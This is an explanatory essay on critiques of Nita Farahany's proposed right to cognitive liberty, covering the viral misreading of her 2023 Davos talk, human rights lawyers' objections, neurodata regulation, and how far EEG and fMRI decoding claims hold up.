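# Criticisms of Nita Farahany's cognitive liberty framework and the replies to them

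## What Farahany proposes and how the Davos talk was misread

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, argues for a human right to cognitive liberty, meaning self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. She is responding to neurotechnology, devices that record or alter brain and nerve activity. Mining and trucking companies already put brain sensors in hard hats and caps, and consumer firms have begun to build them into headphones and earbuds. Farahany's book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) makes the case to general readers. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of politicians and executives, lists another book by Farahany, *Cognitive Extinction*, for March 2027.

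Farahany's proposal is one of several for neurorights, which are proposed rights specific to the brain and mind. Some critics say that existing human rights already provide enough protection, others that the machines read far less than Farahany suggests, or that the right would be too easily overridden to be worth much. Farahany also gave a talk at Davos in January 2023, two months before the book appeared, and viewers of short clips mistakenly thought Farahany was promoting the surveillance that the book argues against.

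### What the sensors pick up

Most wearable neurotechnology uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head or in the ear. The signal is noisy because the sensors also pick up blinks and muscle twitches. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) infers brain activity from blood flow and needs a scanner too large to wear. Neither kind of recording is very informative without decoding, which is the use of a trained algorithm to infer from brain recordings what a person perceives, feels or thinks.

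### One new right and three old ones

*The Battle for Your Brain* (Grimm and Farahany, 2024), a published conversation with the same title as Farahany's book, traces her version of the idea to 2012. That year she wrote two law review articles on whether the US Constitution would protect criminal defendants against neuroscience. She concluded that it probably would not, because neither the Fourth Amendment, on unreasonable searches, nor the Fifth, on self-incrimination, had developed with a technique in mind that could bypass the conscious person and access mental states directly.

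Farahany's later framework would make cognitive liberty an overarching right in international law and update three existing rights to match. In *Neurotech Poses An Immediate Threat To Our 'Last Bastion Of Freedom'* (Jashinsky, 2023), she said the Human Rights Committee could do this without the world's governments having to meet and adopt anything. The committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. It could make the changes through its opinions and its "general comments", which guide states on how to read each right.

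Farahany admitted that she struggled over whether to call cognitive liberty a new right or only something derived from the other three. She chose "new" for both legal and expressive reasons, since naming a right lets people know what the norm is. So the framework is less radical in how it works than the phrase "new human right" makes it sound.

Privacy, the first of the three, is already a human right. Farahany thinks it implicitly includes mental privacy, which is protection against others obtaining or using information about one's mental states. The update would make that explicit.

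Freedom of thought is also an established right, but in practice it has mostly protected freedom of religion and belief. Farahany would interpret it as a ban on interfering with, manipulating or punishing thoughts of any kind.

Self-determination needs the biggest change. International law has treated it as a collective, political right of peoples. Farahany also wants an individual right to mental self-determination, which would let each person decide what to learn about their own brain and what to change in it. She gave Grimm everyday examples, such as having a glass of wine or going to law school. The right would also cover enhancement and access to one's own brain data, similar to the access people now have to their heart rate.

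The third part, mental self-determination, is easy to overlook, and it explains much of the reception at Davos. A framework of only mental privacy and freedom of thought would only limit neurotechnology. Mental self-determination means the framework also defends the technology, provided that the wearer controls the device. On Duke Law's podcast *'The Battle for Your Brain' by Prof. Nita Farahany*, Farahany said she framed the book around the technology's positive uses and the ways people could use it for themselves, an enthusiasm that will seem odd to anyone expecting her to campaign against brain sensors.

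### Which rights can give way

Human rights lawyers distinguish absolute rights, which no competing interest can justify limiting, from relative rights, which the law may limit proportionately and for a strong enough reason.

Grimm and Farahany treat freedom of thought as an absolute right and mental privacy as a relative one. Freedom of thought is much narrower, "only about literally what you're thinking or seeing in your mind". Mental privacy covers far more, and it can be weighed against society's interests. In a question-and-answer piece for the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, Farahany said an outsider would need a bona fide legal exception to access someone's brain data. The exception would have to be narrowly tailored to a specific use and purpose, and the interest served would have to justify the intrusion.

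Farahany's standing example is the sleepy lorry driver. Long-haul drivers in the United States already work with cameras pointed at their faces. Farahany told The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, that a driver has no strong privacy interest in how sleepy they are at the wheel. An employer could therefore monitor fatigue, so long as the system extracts only that measure and overwrites the rest of the recording. Critics strongly question whether employers should get even that much. People would still hold these rights by default, Farahany said in Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?* (2022), and "the exceptions have to be legally carved out".

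Farahany calls mental self-determination an individual right but does not say clearly whether it is absolute or relative. In the interview with Jashinsky, while explaining the debt to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, Farahany also said that "all rights are relative, they're not absolute", which contradicts the 2024 statement about freedom of thought. The 2024 statement is probably the better guide, because it takes the rights one at a time, while the earlier remark was a passing comment on liberty in general. If the earlier remark still applies to any of the rights, it applies to mental self-determination, which would make that right relative. It would also be odd for a right to alter one's own brain to override every law on drugs or medical devices.

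The boundary between the absolute right to freedom of thought and the relative right to mental privacy matters more. Tiredness plainly falls under the relative right, and a sentence someone is silently composing falls under the absolute one. But Farahany also worries about an EEG headset that records how a person's brain reacts to photographs of Democrats and Republicans. That reaction is not literally a thought, but it may reveal a political opinion. On the narrow definition of thought, it seems to be protected only by mental privacy, which can be balanced against other interests, at least until someone punishes the person for it.

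Farahany's framework starts with human rights law, but she also wants national legislation, redesigned products, and tax incentives for companies whose income depends on harvesting attention. The right to cognitive liberty would also cover addictive algorithms and social media. Farahany presents neurotechnology first partly because it makes the stakes easier to grasp. She told Jashinsky that talk of manipulative marketing feels remote, but that people understand at once what is at stake "if I literally put sensors on your head". The Davos talk likewise opened with neurotechnology, the most vivid case.

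### The talk of 19 January 2023

The World Economic Forum's session page, *Ready for Brain Transparency?* (2023), gives the topic as a question about how to uphold "data privacy and personal freedom" as brains become more transparent. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, moderated the session, which ran a little over half an hour.

The talk began with an animation about an office worker whose earbuds record brain activity. The worker notices an odd trend in their stress readings and sends the data to a doctor. Their mind drifts to a colleague, but the office forbids romance, so they return to their memo. The boss, who also sees the data, awards them a bonus for good brain metrics. The next day, police arrest a co-worker for wire fraud and look for accomplices among people whose brain activity was synchronised with his. The office worker is innocent, but has been secretly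 planning a start-up with the arrested man.

The synchronisation has some basis in fact. Farahany explained on The Jordan Harbinger Show that the brainwaves of people who work closely together tend to synchronise, and that an employer could look for this pattern among staff with no official reason to collaborate, perhaps to detect a union drive. How reliably earbuds could do this is part of the wider dispute about decoding.

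After the animation, Farahany turned to existing technology. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted the talk at length, including the statement that "in 5,000 companies across the world" employees already have their brainwaves monitored for fatigue. That figure counts the customers of one vendor, SmartCap, a Brisbane manufacturer whose device monitors for the microsleeps that precede accidents. Duke Magazine reports that more than 5,000 companies, in industries from mining to aviation, have adopted its technology. The figure doesn't show how many workers wear the device or whether they had a choice, and it concerns monitoring for drowsiness rather than for daydreams like those in the cartoon.

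Farahany's recommendations depended on the purpose of the monitoring. She welcomed monitoring for fatigue where a sleeping driver could kill people. She was warier of monitoring for productivity, because workers resist it and it damages morale. She recommended giving attention-tracking tools to employees so they could manage their own focus, and said managers should not base decisions about performance on the readings. These recommendations roughly follow her framework, with fatigue monitoring as a limited exception to mental privacy and employees' use of focus tools as a form of mental self-determination. She also warned in the talk that neurotechnology done badly "could become the most oppressive technology we've ever introduced".

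### The clip and the conspiracy

Ten days later Jeremy Loffredo tweeted that a speaker at Davos had explained how a boss "will" use brainwave data from your ear pods to make you more productive, and how the data would help the authorities fight crime. *'What you think, what you feel'*, a hostile article on the talk in the conservative American outlet TheBlaze, embedded the tweet. Almost the same sentence appeared on Telegram above a four-and-a-half-minute clip. Both posts misquote the session's title as "Are you ready for brain transparency?", so one very likely copied the other or both copied a third.

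The argument behind the posts is roughly that a speaker at Davos showed bosses and police reading workers' brains, that powerful people use Davos to announce what they intend to do to everyone else, and that the cartoon is therefore a plan. The first premise is accurate. The second is a general suspicion of the Forum, which the clip does not support. Even if one grants that suspicion, the conclusion fails because Farahany presented the scenario as something to avoid, and the word "will" turns her warning into an announcement.

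The subject was not leaked either, since *They're already here* (2016) had discussed employers and brain monitoring on the World Economic Forum's own website more than six years earlier. It quoted Farahany on how SmartCap devices could go well beyond detecting drowsiness and track when someone was productive or paying attention.

TheBlaze's article is a less clear-cut case than the clip. It says Farahany "hyped" the technology, and it quotes her line "We as a society should want that" in a passage about brain surveillance and pre-emptive intervention, though the example she was discussing was truck drivers falling asleep. But it also reports that she wanted attention tracking to be optional for employees, and to bring them benefits and no penalties. The article is slanted, but it does include her main condition.

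### The complaint about tone

Mainstream critics made a different charge. Hamilton Nolan, in a Guardian column, suggested that Farahany's professional surroundings might have led her to believe, falsely, that corporations won't do terrible things for an extra dollar of profit. Futurism called the talk glib and its enthusiasm off-putting.

Futurism's sarcastic article argues that Farahany offered her audience a false dichotomy between good and bad monitoring. She described one future where employers use brain monitoring to oppress and another where it "empowers individuals". The good future depends on employees being free to decide whether to wear the sensors. Futurism objects that employees mostly lack that kind of power now, and that Farahany didn't explain in the talk how they would get it. It argues that presenting only these two futures gets people used to the devices and obscures the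 option of refusing them altogether. The article adds that the people in the room were executives and investors, who would be making the "choice" on everyone else's behalf.

Selective editing doesn't explain Futurism's objection, since it quoted Farahany's caveats, including her statement that "we can't literally decode complex thoughts just yet". Some of the other remarks it quoted do sound indulgent. Farahany said that surveillance for productivity had become normal "maybe with good reason", and cited a survey in which nine out of ten employees admitted to wasting time at work. TheBlaze reports that when Thompson remarked that all CEOs would surely use the technology responsibly, Farahany laughed along with the audience. Her laugh could have expressed shared scepticism or complacency.

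Farahany's framework addresses employers' power over workers through a legal right that puts the burden on the employer, so that workers need not rely on anyone's goodwill. Futurism's account of the talk omits this right, and TheBlaze's mentions it only briefly, as something societies would have to think about alongside best practices for business. If the talk gave it as little weight, the critics had reason to think the remedy was thin, but they were wrong if they took the talk for the whole of Farahany's position. Naming the right does not settle the harder question of whether it can make consent between a boss and an employee meaningful.

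### The fact-check, checked

On 2 February 2023, the Singapore fact-checking outlet Black Dot Research published *Will brainwave data from earpods be used for workplace surveillance?*, which traced the Telegram clip to the full session and found that the clip left out significant sections. According to Black Dot, Farahany used the animation in the full session to show that the technology for the future it depicted already exists and that people still have time to decide how to use it. Farahany then argued against using it for surveillance. The clip therefore misrepresented Farahany, though Black Dot did not claim to know whether the editor intended this.

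The fact-check is convincing on that point but not in its final verdict, which rates as "false" the idea that employers or the state will use brainwave data for surveillance. Yet the same article reports, without disputing it, that more than 5,000 companies already monitor their employees' brainwaves for fatigue. An employer who checks a miner's EEG for signs of drowsiness is conducting workplace surveillance, even if the reason is good.

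Black Dot treated two claims as one. The first is that Farahany's talk announced or endorsed a programme of brain surveillance. The full recording refutes this, so a verdict of "misleading about the speaker" would have been sound. The second is that employers and governments will use brain data to watch people. A recording of a talk cannot refute that prediction, and Farahany gave evidence for it in the talk. She gives more in her work with Grimm, where they write that governments use neurotechnology to interrogate criminal suspects.

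The fact-check also slightly oversimplifies Farahany's view. In the talk, she favoured fatigue monitoring by employers in dangerous jobs, so she did not oppose all surveillance. That exception follows from her treating mental privacy as a relative right, and the more serious critics start with it.

### Farahany's reply

Farahany answered the misreading in March 2023, when Jashinsky raised the Guardian column and noted that the forthcoming book made the point about corporate greed that Nolan thought Farahany had missed. Farahany replied that the talk had made it too. The animation came from the scenario that opens the book and was meant to show the full gravity of the problem before the talk narrowed to the workplace. "People thought I was advocating for that scenario," Farahany said, when it was "the dystopian thing that we need to be worried about". Farahany blamed viewers who watch "tiny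 clips", which had taken the talk "completely out of context", but saw a silver lining in that the clips had got people riled up and into the conversation.

This reply adequately answers the Telegram post, and the full session supports it. It is a weaker answer to Futurism, whose writer had clearly seen more than the tiny clips and never accused Farahany of wanting the cartoon to come true. The interview's only answer to the complaint that the talk made monitoring sound normal is a general one, that a right to cognitive liberty would switch the default in the individual's favour.

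Farahany did not mention Davos on The Jordan Harbinger Show, but several remarks there are relevant to the talk. Farahany distinguished the subject from the long-held belief of some people that they are being tracked through chips in their brains, "which they're not". Farahany said that employers' probing staff for thoughts about unions or start-ups, or reading a worker's reaction to a pay offer during a negotiation, should not "be on the table", and that widespread brain surveillance of employees would make workplaces "truly dystopian". In a passage from the book quoted in Stanford Law School's *Orwell's Last Fortress of Freedom*, Farahany warns that if governments can track the contents of brains, "they can arrest us and punish us for thought crimes". Farahany used the office-worker scenario again on The TED AI Show's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024), with the worker wearing employer-issued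 earbuds in 2035.

The silver lining is hard to reconcile with a remark Farahany made to Harbinger. Speaking of relatives in Iran who will not discuss politics even inside a car, she said that surveillance silences people whether or not anyone is listening, and that just believing one's thoughts are monitored could do the same. If she is right, a viral clip that convinces people their boss will soon read their minds does some of the harm that cognitive liberty is meant to prevent.

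## The objection that existing law already protects the mind

Several human rights lawyers share most of Farahany's worries but see no need for a new right. People fear that someone will use neurotechnology to manipulate their minds or read them by force, or that a government will punish them for a thought. The lawyers argue that the existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought, along with data protection law, already cover these harms, so a new right would mostly add vague wording. They also argue that a longer list of human rights would weaken the ones already on it.

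The middle step depends on what the treaties contain. *Minding Rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023) searches the main ones for protections of the mind. The table groups the treaty articles by the harm they would cover.

| Feared harm | Existing right | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Forced reading | Privacy | Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 12; International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, 17; European Convention on Human Rights, 8; American Convention on Human Rights, 11; EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, 7 and 8 |
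| Forced reading | Freedom not to express oneself | International Covenant, 19; European Convention, 10; American Convention, 13; EU Charter, 11 |
| Manipulation | Mental integrity | UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, 17; American Convention, 5(1); EU Charter, 3(1); European Convention, 8, through case law |
| All three | Freedom of thought | Universal Declaration, 18; International Covenant, 18 |

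Freedom of thought is the strongest of these protections because the law allows no exceptions to the inner freedom to hold a thought. This presumably means that a government may not punish anyone for a thought.

These protections have more gaps than the table shows. The International Covenant has no explicit right to mental integrity, and the disabilities convention protects that right only for people with disabilities. Ligthart and colleagues found that the freedom not to express oneself had received little attention in theory or practice. They also called it an open question how far freedom of thought protects brain data that could be used to infer a person's mental states.

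This is probably why few scholars think the law can stay exactly as it is. Ligthart and colleagues say that view is rare in academic writing, though they often hear it in legal and policy meetings. Critics of neurorights more often argue that courts and committees should reinterpret existing rights, and so they concede that those rights don't yet fully protect the mind.

### Bublitz's case against five other rights

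The most detailed attack comes from Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, in *Novel Neurorights* (2022). Bublitz criticised the Neurorights Initiative, a Columbia University group that wanted to add five rights to human rights documents: rights to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. Bublitz concluded that people should stop lobbying for these rights. The paper was not aimed at Farahany, whose book *The Battle for Your Brain* appeared a year later.

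The Initiative argued that nobody in 1948 could imagine neurotechnology, so the Universal Declaration does not address it. Bublitz accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion, because drafters write human rights in abstract terms so that they apply to unforeseen cases, and courts and UN committees keep developing them. Anyone who wants a new right should therefore first show a gap in existing law. Bublitz thought the Initiative had skipped this step, and found it hard to identify a legal case that would be decided differently under its proposed rights.

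Bublitz then tested the five rights against criteria that the human rights scholar Philip Alston proposed in 1984. Among other things, a new right should protect something fundamentally important, fit existing law without repeating it, be able to win very broad international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. The rights to personal identity and free will are not precise enough. The Initiative wanted to stop technology from disrupting "the sense of self", and Bublitz asks whether the phrase also covers the trauma of refugee children who see their parents drown.

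Mental privacy is precise enough, but Bublitz thinks it repeats what the general right to privacy already implies. The 1890 article that founded American privacy law described a person's right to decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". Anyone who wants a separate right has to explain why privacy of the mind differs in principle from privacy of the bedroom.

These arguments stem from a worry about rights inflation. If every important interest becomes a human right, the label loses its force in political struggles. Human rights also restrict what elected lawmakers may do, so a carelessly drafted one can do harm. For example, a strict right over brain data could obstruct useful research or keep evidence out of court.

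Only some of these objections apply to Farahany. Bublitz complained that the Initiative's rights had no legal scholarship behind them, but he made an exception for mental privacy, citing one of Farahany's 2012 articles. The redundancy objection also has little force against her, since she agrees that privacy already includes the mind and only wants a UN committee to say so. Inflation is a smaller worry with her one overarching right than with the Initiative's five, but vagueness is a bigger one, because a right that is supposed to cover wine, law school and social media is at least as broad as anything on the Initiative's list.

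### Rainey and the privilege to think

Stephen Rainey, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* (2023) that mental integrity and cognitive liberty are the wrong kind of thing to be human rights. Rainey doesn't discuss Farahany and takes definitions of cognitive liberty from other writers.

The argument relies on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who noticed that lawyers use the word "right" for several relations between people. A claim-right puts a duty on somebody else. If a writer has a claim-right to credit for their work, anyone who uses it has a duty to acknowledge them. A privilege means that a person is free to do something and nobody else has a right to stop them, but it puts no duty on anyone. Self-defence is a privilege, so a bystander who tries to talk the victim out of fighting back breaches no duty. If someone pins the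 victim down, the legal wrong is the assault on their body.

Rainey then asks what duties a claim-right to cognitive liberty would create. If everyone had a duty not to interfere with other people's thinking, a logic student could seek legal recourse against a teacher for correcting a bad inference. Telling a friend that the number 9 bus goes to Aldwych and not to Shepherd's Bush would also breach that duty. Mental integrity has the same problem, because the law imposes no general duty to ensure that others are never misled. Rainey therefore concludes that both are privileges rather than claim-rights. The breach of a human right should bring a remedy, but a privilege alone offers none.

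Rainey recommends data protection law for the devices themselves, because every neurotechnology works on processed recordings and the threat can be regulated through them. Rainey also considers an evil hypnotist, a stand-in for a future machine that plants thoughts, and replies that the hypnotist would have to act physically on the victim, so the law could treat the act as assault or coercion.

The classroom and bus examples don't establish as much as Rainey needs, because rights rarely forbid everything that touches their subject. A right to mental integrity needn't make it unlawful to correct someone about a bus, just as a right to bodily integrity doesn't make it unlawful to brush against someone on a train. Ligthart and colleagues, in a paper Rainey co-wrote, say that such a right would have to separate violations from harmless influences such as honest argument. That line will sometimes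 be hard to draw. But a duty not to decode someone's brain activity without permission is clear, and the data laws Rainey prefers would impose a very similar duty.

Rainey thinks that unconditional protection for the freedom to adopt a belief "looks incoherent", because people are entitled to beliefs by reasons, not rights. But this argument also counts against existing law, since Article 18 of the Covenant already includes that freedom. Bublitz reaches a similar conclusion to Rainey's, but the two arguments don't fit together well, because Bublitz wants lawyers to develop existing rights, including freedom of thought, and nobody can argue for that while holding that the right makes no sense.

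Rainey's point has some force against the mental self-determination part of Farahany's framework. The freedom to have a glass of wine looks like a privilege, since nobody has a duty to provide the wine. Another of Hohfeld's categories, immunity, might suit Farahany better, though Rainey describes it and then sets it aside. An immunity puts its holder beyond someone else's legal power. A right that stopped a parliament from banning safe ways of altering one's own mind would be an immunity against the state. Constitutions contain many such immunities, but Farahany would still have to say that this is what she means.

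### How new is the new right?

In a prominent early case for new rights, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno suggested that existing rights might not be enough and proposed four more, including cognitive liberty. Timo Istace, in *Establishing Neurorights* (2025), compares that strategy with deriving protections from rights that states have already accepted. A UN committee derived the right to adequate housing by explaining that an adequate standard of living has to include it. The right to a clean environment, by contrast, was new, and the UN Human Rights Council recognised it in a resolution.

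Istace prefers to derive rights from existing ones because a derived right has a clear place in the current system and avoids the treaty negotiations that a binding new right would probably need. Istace admits that repeated derivation can dilute an old right too, but the danger seems small here because mental privacy and autonomy are close to the core of the rights in question. Istace says Farahany's proposal "leans towards" new stand-alone rights but gives few legal details.

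That classification fits Farahany's label better than her method. She wants the Human Rights Committee to update three existing rights, partly through general comments, which Istace lists among the tools of derivation. Her answer to the whole objection is more or less that most of the protection would come from updating existing rights, while cognitive liberty would be the organising principle that connects the updates and makes their purpose clear. Farahany has apparently not replied to Bublitz, Rainey or Istace by name.

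A general comment usually interprets one right, while neurotechnology affects several, so Istace doubts that the format suits the problem. An organising principle might help by keeping separate comments consistent with each other, but it could do that without being a right. The UN has so far shown little interest in creating a new right. The Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to look into neurotechnology, and the draft report of February 2024 recommended a general comment on freedom of thought and mental integrity but did not recommend considering new rights. This approach is close to Farahany's plan without the overarching right.

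The best evidence that the two camps are close is that Farahany, Bublitz and Rainey co-wrote *Minding Rights* with seventeen others. *Minding Rights* calls it "beyond question" that established human rights apply to many conceivable uses of neurotechnology. It treats mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty as separate moral concerns that the law has to consider, but takes no position on whether any of them needs a new right. It also notes that not every author agrees with every point, so the shared authorship doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

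Still, the paper presents Farahany's cognitive liberty as a "bundle of rights" that translates into human rights to freedom of thought, self-determination, mental privacy and mental integrity. Bublitz could accept much of that. Istace reports that in 2020 Bublitz even suggested that a right to mental self-determination could add protection against drugs, advertising and nudging as well as brain devices. On privacy and freedom of thought, Farahany and Bublitz now seem to disagree mostly about a name.

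### From peoples to persons

An individual right to self-determination is harder to find in existing law. Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives the right to "all peoples", who may use it to choose their political status. The Human Rights Committee said in 1994 that individuals cannot bring complaints to it under that article.

Reading the article as a right of each person over their own brain would be a much bigger stretch than the housing example. A home is plainly part of an adequate standard of living, but taking a cognitive enhancer is not part of a people's choice of government. Individual self-determination looks like a new right rather than an update of the collective right whose name it shares, and the critics are correct to resist it as an update.

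The right to privacy is a better basis for mental self-determination. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that the right to private life covers mental integrity, a general right to self-determination, and control over one's personal data. Ligthart and colleagues think that a right to mental self-determination "may well fit" within it, although the Court has not yet said so. The Covenant's article on privacy might support the same reading, because UN human rights bodies describe privacy as an area of "autonomous development, interaction and liberty". Farahany would lose the link with the self-determination of peoples but keep nearly all the content. The right would also be relative, which a right to mental self-determination probably has to be anyway.

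Some of that content, such as a right to enhance oneself, will still be difficult to derive. Refusing an unwanted change to one's brain fits easily under mental integrity, and most privacy laws already let people see data about themselves. But Bublitz points out that three international treaties regulate drugs, the most common means of enhancement, and that people in different cultures reasonably disagree about whether enhancement is good. Because existing law often conflicts with a right to enhancement, this part of Farahany's proposal isn't redundant, but she also can't really present it as an update and would have to defend it as something new.

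### Is brain data special?

Bublitz also objects to what he calls neuroexceptionalism, which means treating anything that concerns the brain as different in kind. He asks what sets brain data apart from a person's Google searches, the movements stored on their phone, or their bank records. If the difference is that brain data is sensitive, the law already has a category for sensitive data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of health data, genetic data and other sensitive categories, with listed exceptions. Lawmakers could simply add "neurodata" to the list of sensitive categories.

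Farahany's presentation of the subject invites this criticism because she leads with sensors on people's heads, but her view of regulation doesn't. She has said that neurotechnology, generative AI and social media don't need separate regulation, and her most technical work on the question criticises lawmakers for singling out brain data.

In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) propose a category called cognitive biometric data, which includes neural data and any other data from biometric or body sensors that could be used to infer mental states. An EEG recording can reveal whether a person finds something familiar, an eye tracker can show what holds their attention, and a heart monitor can measure how aroused they are. They read the privacy policies of seventeen makers of brain-computer interfaces, virtual or augmented reality headsets, and fitness wearables. All the brain-interface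 and fitness companies said they collect such data in at least some circumstances. A law about brain signals alone would not cover much of this data.

Magee and colleagues propose a remedy close to Bublitz's. They would add cognitive biometrics to the definition of sensitive data in existing privacy laws. Where a country has no such law, they would set a minimum standard covering consent, limits on collection and purpose, access to one's data, and security. Bublitz thinks Article 9 already covers much brain data, but they warn that it may miss data revealing emotions or consumer preferences if the data has no link to health, politics or another listed category. Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2* summarises a panel with a similar disagreement. Damien Eke argued that the EU regulation doesn't explicitly address neural data. The legal researcher Petra Zandonella replied that European privacy rights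 are broad enough and that a new right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty.

The new category doesn't fully answer Bublitz's question, though. It still sorts data by origin, but the test is now whether the data came from sensors on the body instead of sensors on the head. A search history that reveals depression, the comparison Bublitz asked about, falls outside it. Magee and colleagues chose the narrower scope because they thought it would give lawmakers a clearer standard than "mental data" of every kind.

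José M. Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would regulate neurodata by its use. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), Muñoz argues that such rules would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they study, "without freezing science". This fits Farahany's own example of the lorry driver, since an employer could use the same EEG recording either to warn a sleepy driver or to find out how the driver reacts to a politician.

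Rules about use also have a weakness, since they depend on somebody noticing the misuse. Magee and colleagues found that most companies described their purposes in terms as loose as "providing the Services", and nine said they shared de-identified or aggregate data with third parties. Magee and colleagues recommend processing raw data on the wearer's device, which would leave a company with less to misuse. A sensible law probably needs both kinds of rule.

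### What UNESCO and the lawmakers chose

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, chose the broader scope. Farahany and Ienca belonged to the expert group that wrote the first draft of its recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, and the draft included a version of their definition of cognitive biometric data. The idea seems to survive under another name in the 2025 recommendation, which does not bind governments. According to *Mind Your Mind* (2026), a guide from the European neuroscience infrastructure EBRAINS, UNESCO uses the term "indirect neural data" for information from eye trackers, heart monitors and facial analysis that someone can use to infer mental states.

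Most binding laws are narrower. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for neurorights. Emotiv kept Girardi's recordings in its cloud, charged for access to them, and had a privacy policy that allowed sharing for purposes he had never specifically approved.

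Magee and colleagues say that Emotiv had to delete the data as a direct result of Chile's new legislation. This at least partly answers Bublitz, who had wondered which cases new rights would change. But the complaint was about storage, access and consent, which ordinary data protection law already covers, and the same terms would have been just as objectionable for a heart monitor.

California, Colorado and Montana have also passed laws on neural data, and Farahany has criticised the American approach. Colorado's legislators justified their 2024 law by saying that neural data can reveal mental states and emotions. Magee and colleagues reply that eye tracking can reveal these too, yet the law covers other biological data only when someone uses it for identification. Colorado's original definition was broader, but lobbyists got it narrowed.

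The EU and the US federal government have yet to settle the matter. In September 2026, ERA Portal Austria reported that the EU's ethics advisers want to define protections for neurodata, and for inferences from it, under existing data protection law. This is close to what Bublitz suggested, although it still starts with brain data. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, so the Federal Trade Commission must rely on its general powers against unfair or deceptive business practices. The proposed MIND Act would require the Commission to produce a report on what further powers it needs. CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data* says the report would cover "neural and related data", which could include data from the heart monitors and eye trackers that Colorado left out.

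## The objection that brain decoding is overstated

Sceptics of neurotechnology suspect that brain data reveals very little, which would make it less important which law protects that data. They argue that only a real threat justifies a new right, or even an update to an old one. Farahany warns that other people will read our thoughts, but the sceptics reply that machines can't do that, and that perhaps nothing as small as an earbud ever will. They conclude that her framework is premature and that talk of mind reading mostly helps companies sell headsets.

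This argument conflates several claims about what machines can do. One is that a wearable sensor can track a broad state such as fatigue. A more ambitious claim is that a laboratory decoder can recover part of what a cooperative person hears or silently says. The most alarming is that a device can read people's thoughts without their consent.

Farahany's argument depends on the claim about broad states being at least roughly true. Her examples of the sleepy lorry driver and the worker negotiating a raise involve revealing only sleepiness, pleasure or fear. The laboratory results matter to her as a sign of where wearables are heading. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to read thoughts without consent today, because a law can forbid something before anyone can do it. But freedom of thought, on her narrow definition, will have little to do with decoding until someone can read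 thoughts without consent.

### Tired, happy or distracted

Farahany co-wrote one of the harshest assessments of consumer EEG, *The Seductive Allure of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Neurotechnology* (Giattino, Kwong and colleagues, 2019). She and her colleagues wrote that even the best EEG decoding "often barely exceeds chance levels". They thought it had more in common with bite-mark analysis, a discredited forensic technique, than with DNA testing.

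Studies of emotion sometimes report accuracies above 90%, but the algorithm usually has only two to six emotions to choose from, and people have far more than six states of mind in a day. Results for focus and attention are often statistically significant but barely above chance. Laboratories also have advantages that an office lacks. One group produced impressive reconstructions of faces from the EEG of people looking at them, but the researchers had chosen the faces and knew exactly when each appeared.

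Drowsiness is more promising to detect because scientists largely define the stages of sleep by EEG. Giattino and colleagues found a drowsiness detector plausible but wanted proof that it worked for many kinds of driver on real roads, and ideally that it outperformed a camera that detects closing eyes. Farahany's usual example is therefore one of the more believable uses of EEG, with much more evidence behind it than products that score workers' attention or engagement.

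Giattino and colleagues also cite Anna Wexler and Robert Thibault, who wrote in 2018 about headsets sold directly to consumers. The companies market them for "general wellness" while hinting at medical benefits they mostly can't support. One company's website for children's attention-training games alluded prominently to ADHD and carried a less prominent disclaimer.

Farahany still has these doubts. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she called workplace brain metrics "still somewhat of a mess" and said employers might be basing serious decisions on noise. At Stanford she complained that the preambles to American neural data laws mischaracterise the technology. Critics who say consumer EEG is poor therefore mostly agree with her.

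Her forecast has changed, though. The 2019 paper attributed the limits of decoding more to the signal than to the software. Electrical activity shrinks about a thousandfold on its way to the scalp, where noise easily obscures it, so better AI probably wouldn't help much. In the later interview she said that "the more powerful the AI, the more powerful the decoding", but she didn't explain why the signal's limits had come to matter less.

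### The 80% figure

In the same interview, Farahany described a 2023 fMRI study whose decoder had recovered whole paragraphs of what people were "imagining or thinking". She put its accuracy at "80%-plus" and called the result "pretty serious mind reading".

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the study in *Nature Neuroscience*. Their decoder infers words from a scan indirectly. A language model generates possible next words, and a second model, trained on the same person's earlier scans, predicts the brain activity that each candidate would cause. The decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted activity best matches the real scan. Because fMRI is slow, each image mixes the effects of several seconds of speech, so the decoder can recover the gist at best, not a transcript.

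The editors of 80,000 Hours added a note to the transcript explaining that the 80% figure was a BERTScore on one test story of 1,839 words. Participants heard that story in the scanner. The study also decoded imagined stories, but the 80% figure doesn't apply to them.

BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then measures how closely the words of one text match those of another. It is not the percentage of words or thoughts that the decoder got right. Even loosely related English texts tend to score far above zero, so most of the scale between 0 and 0.8 is hardly used. *Open-vocabulary Auditory Neural Decoding Using fMRI-prompted LLM* (2024) reports a test on the same collection of stories, with text as the input instead of brain recordings. One version of the system scored about 0.82 on BERTScore but only about 0.2 on BLEU-1, a measure of shared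 words. For one participant's stories, a better version doubled the score on METEOR, another word-matching measure, but raised BERTScore only from 0.82 to 0.84.

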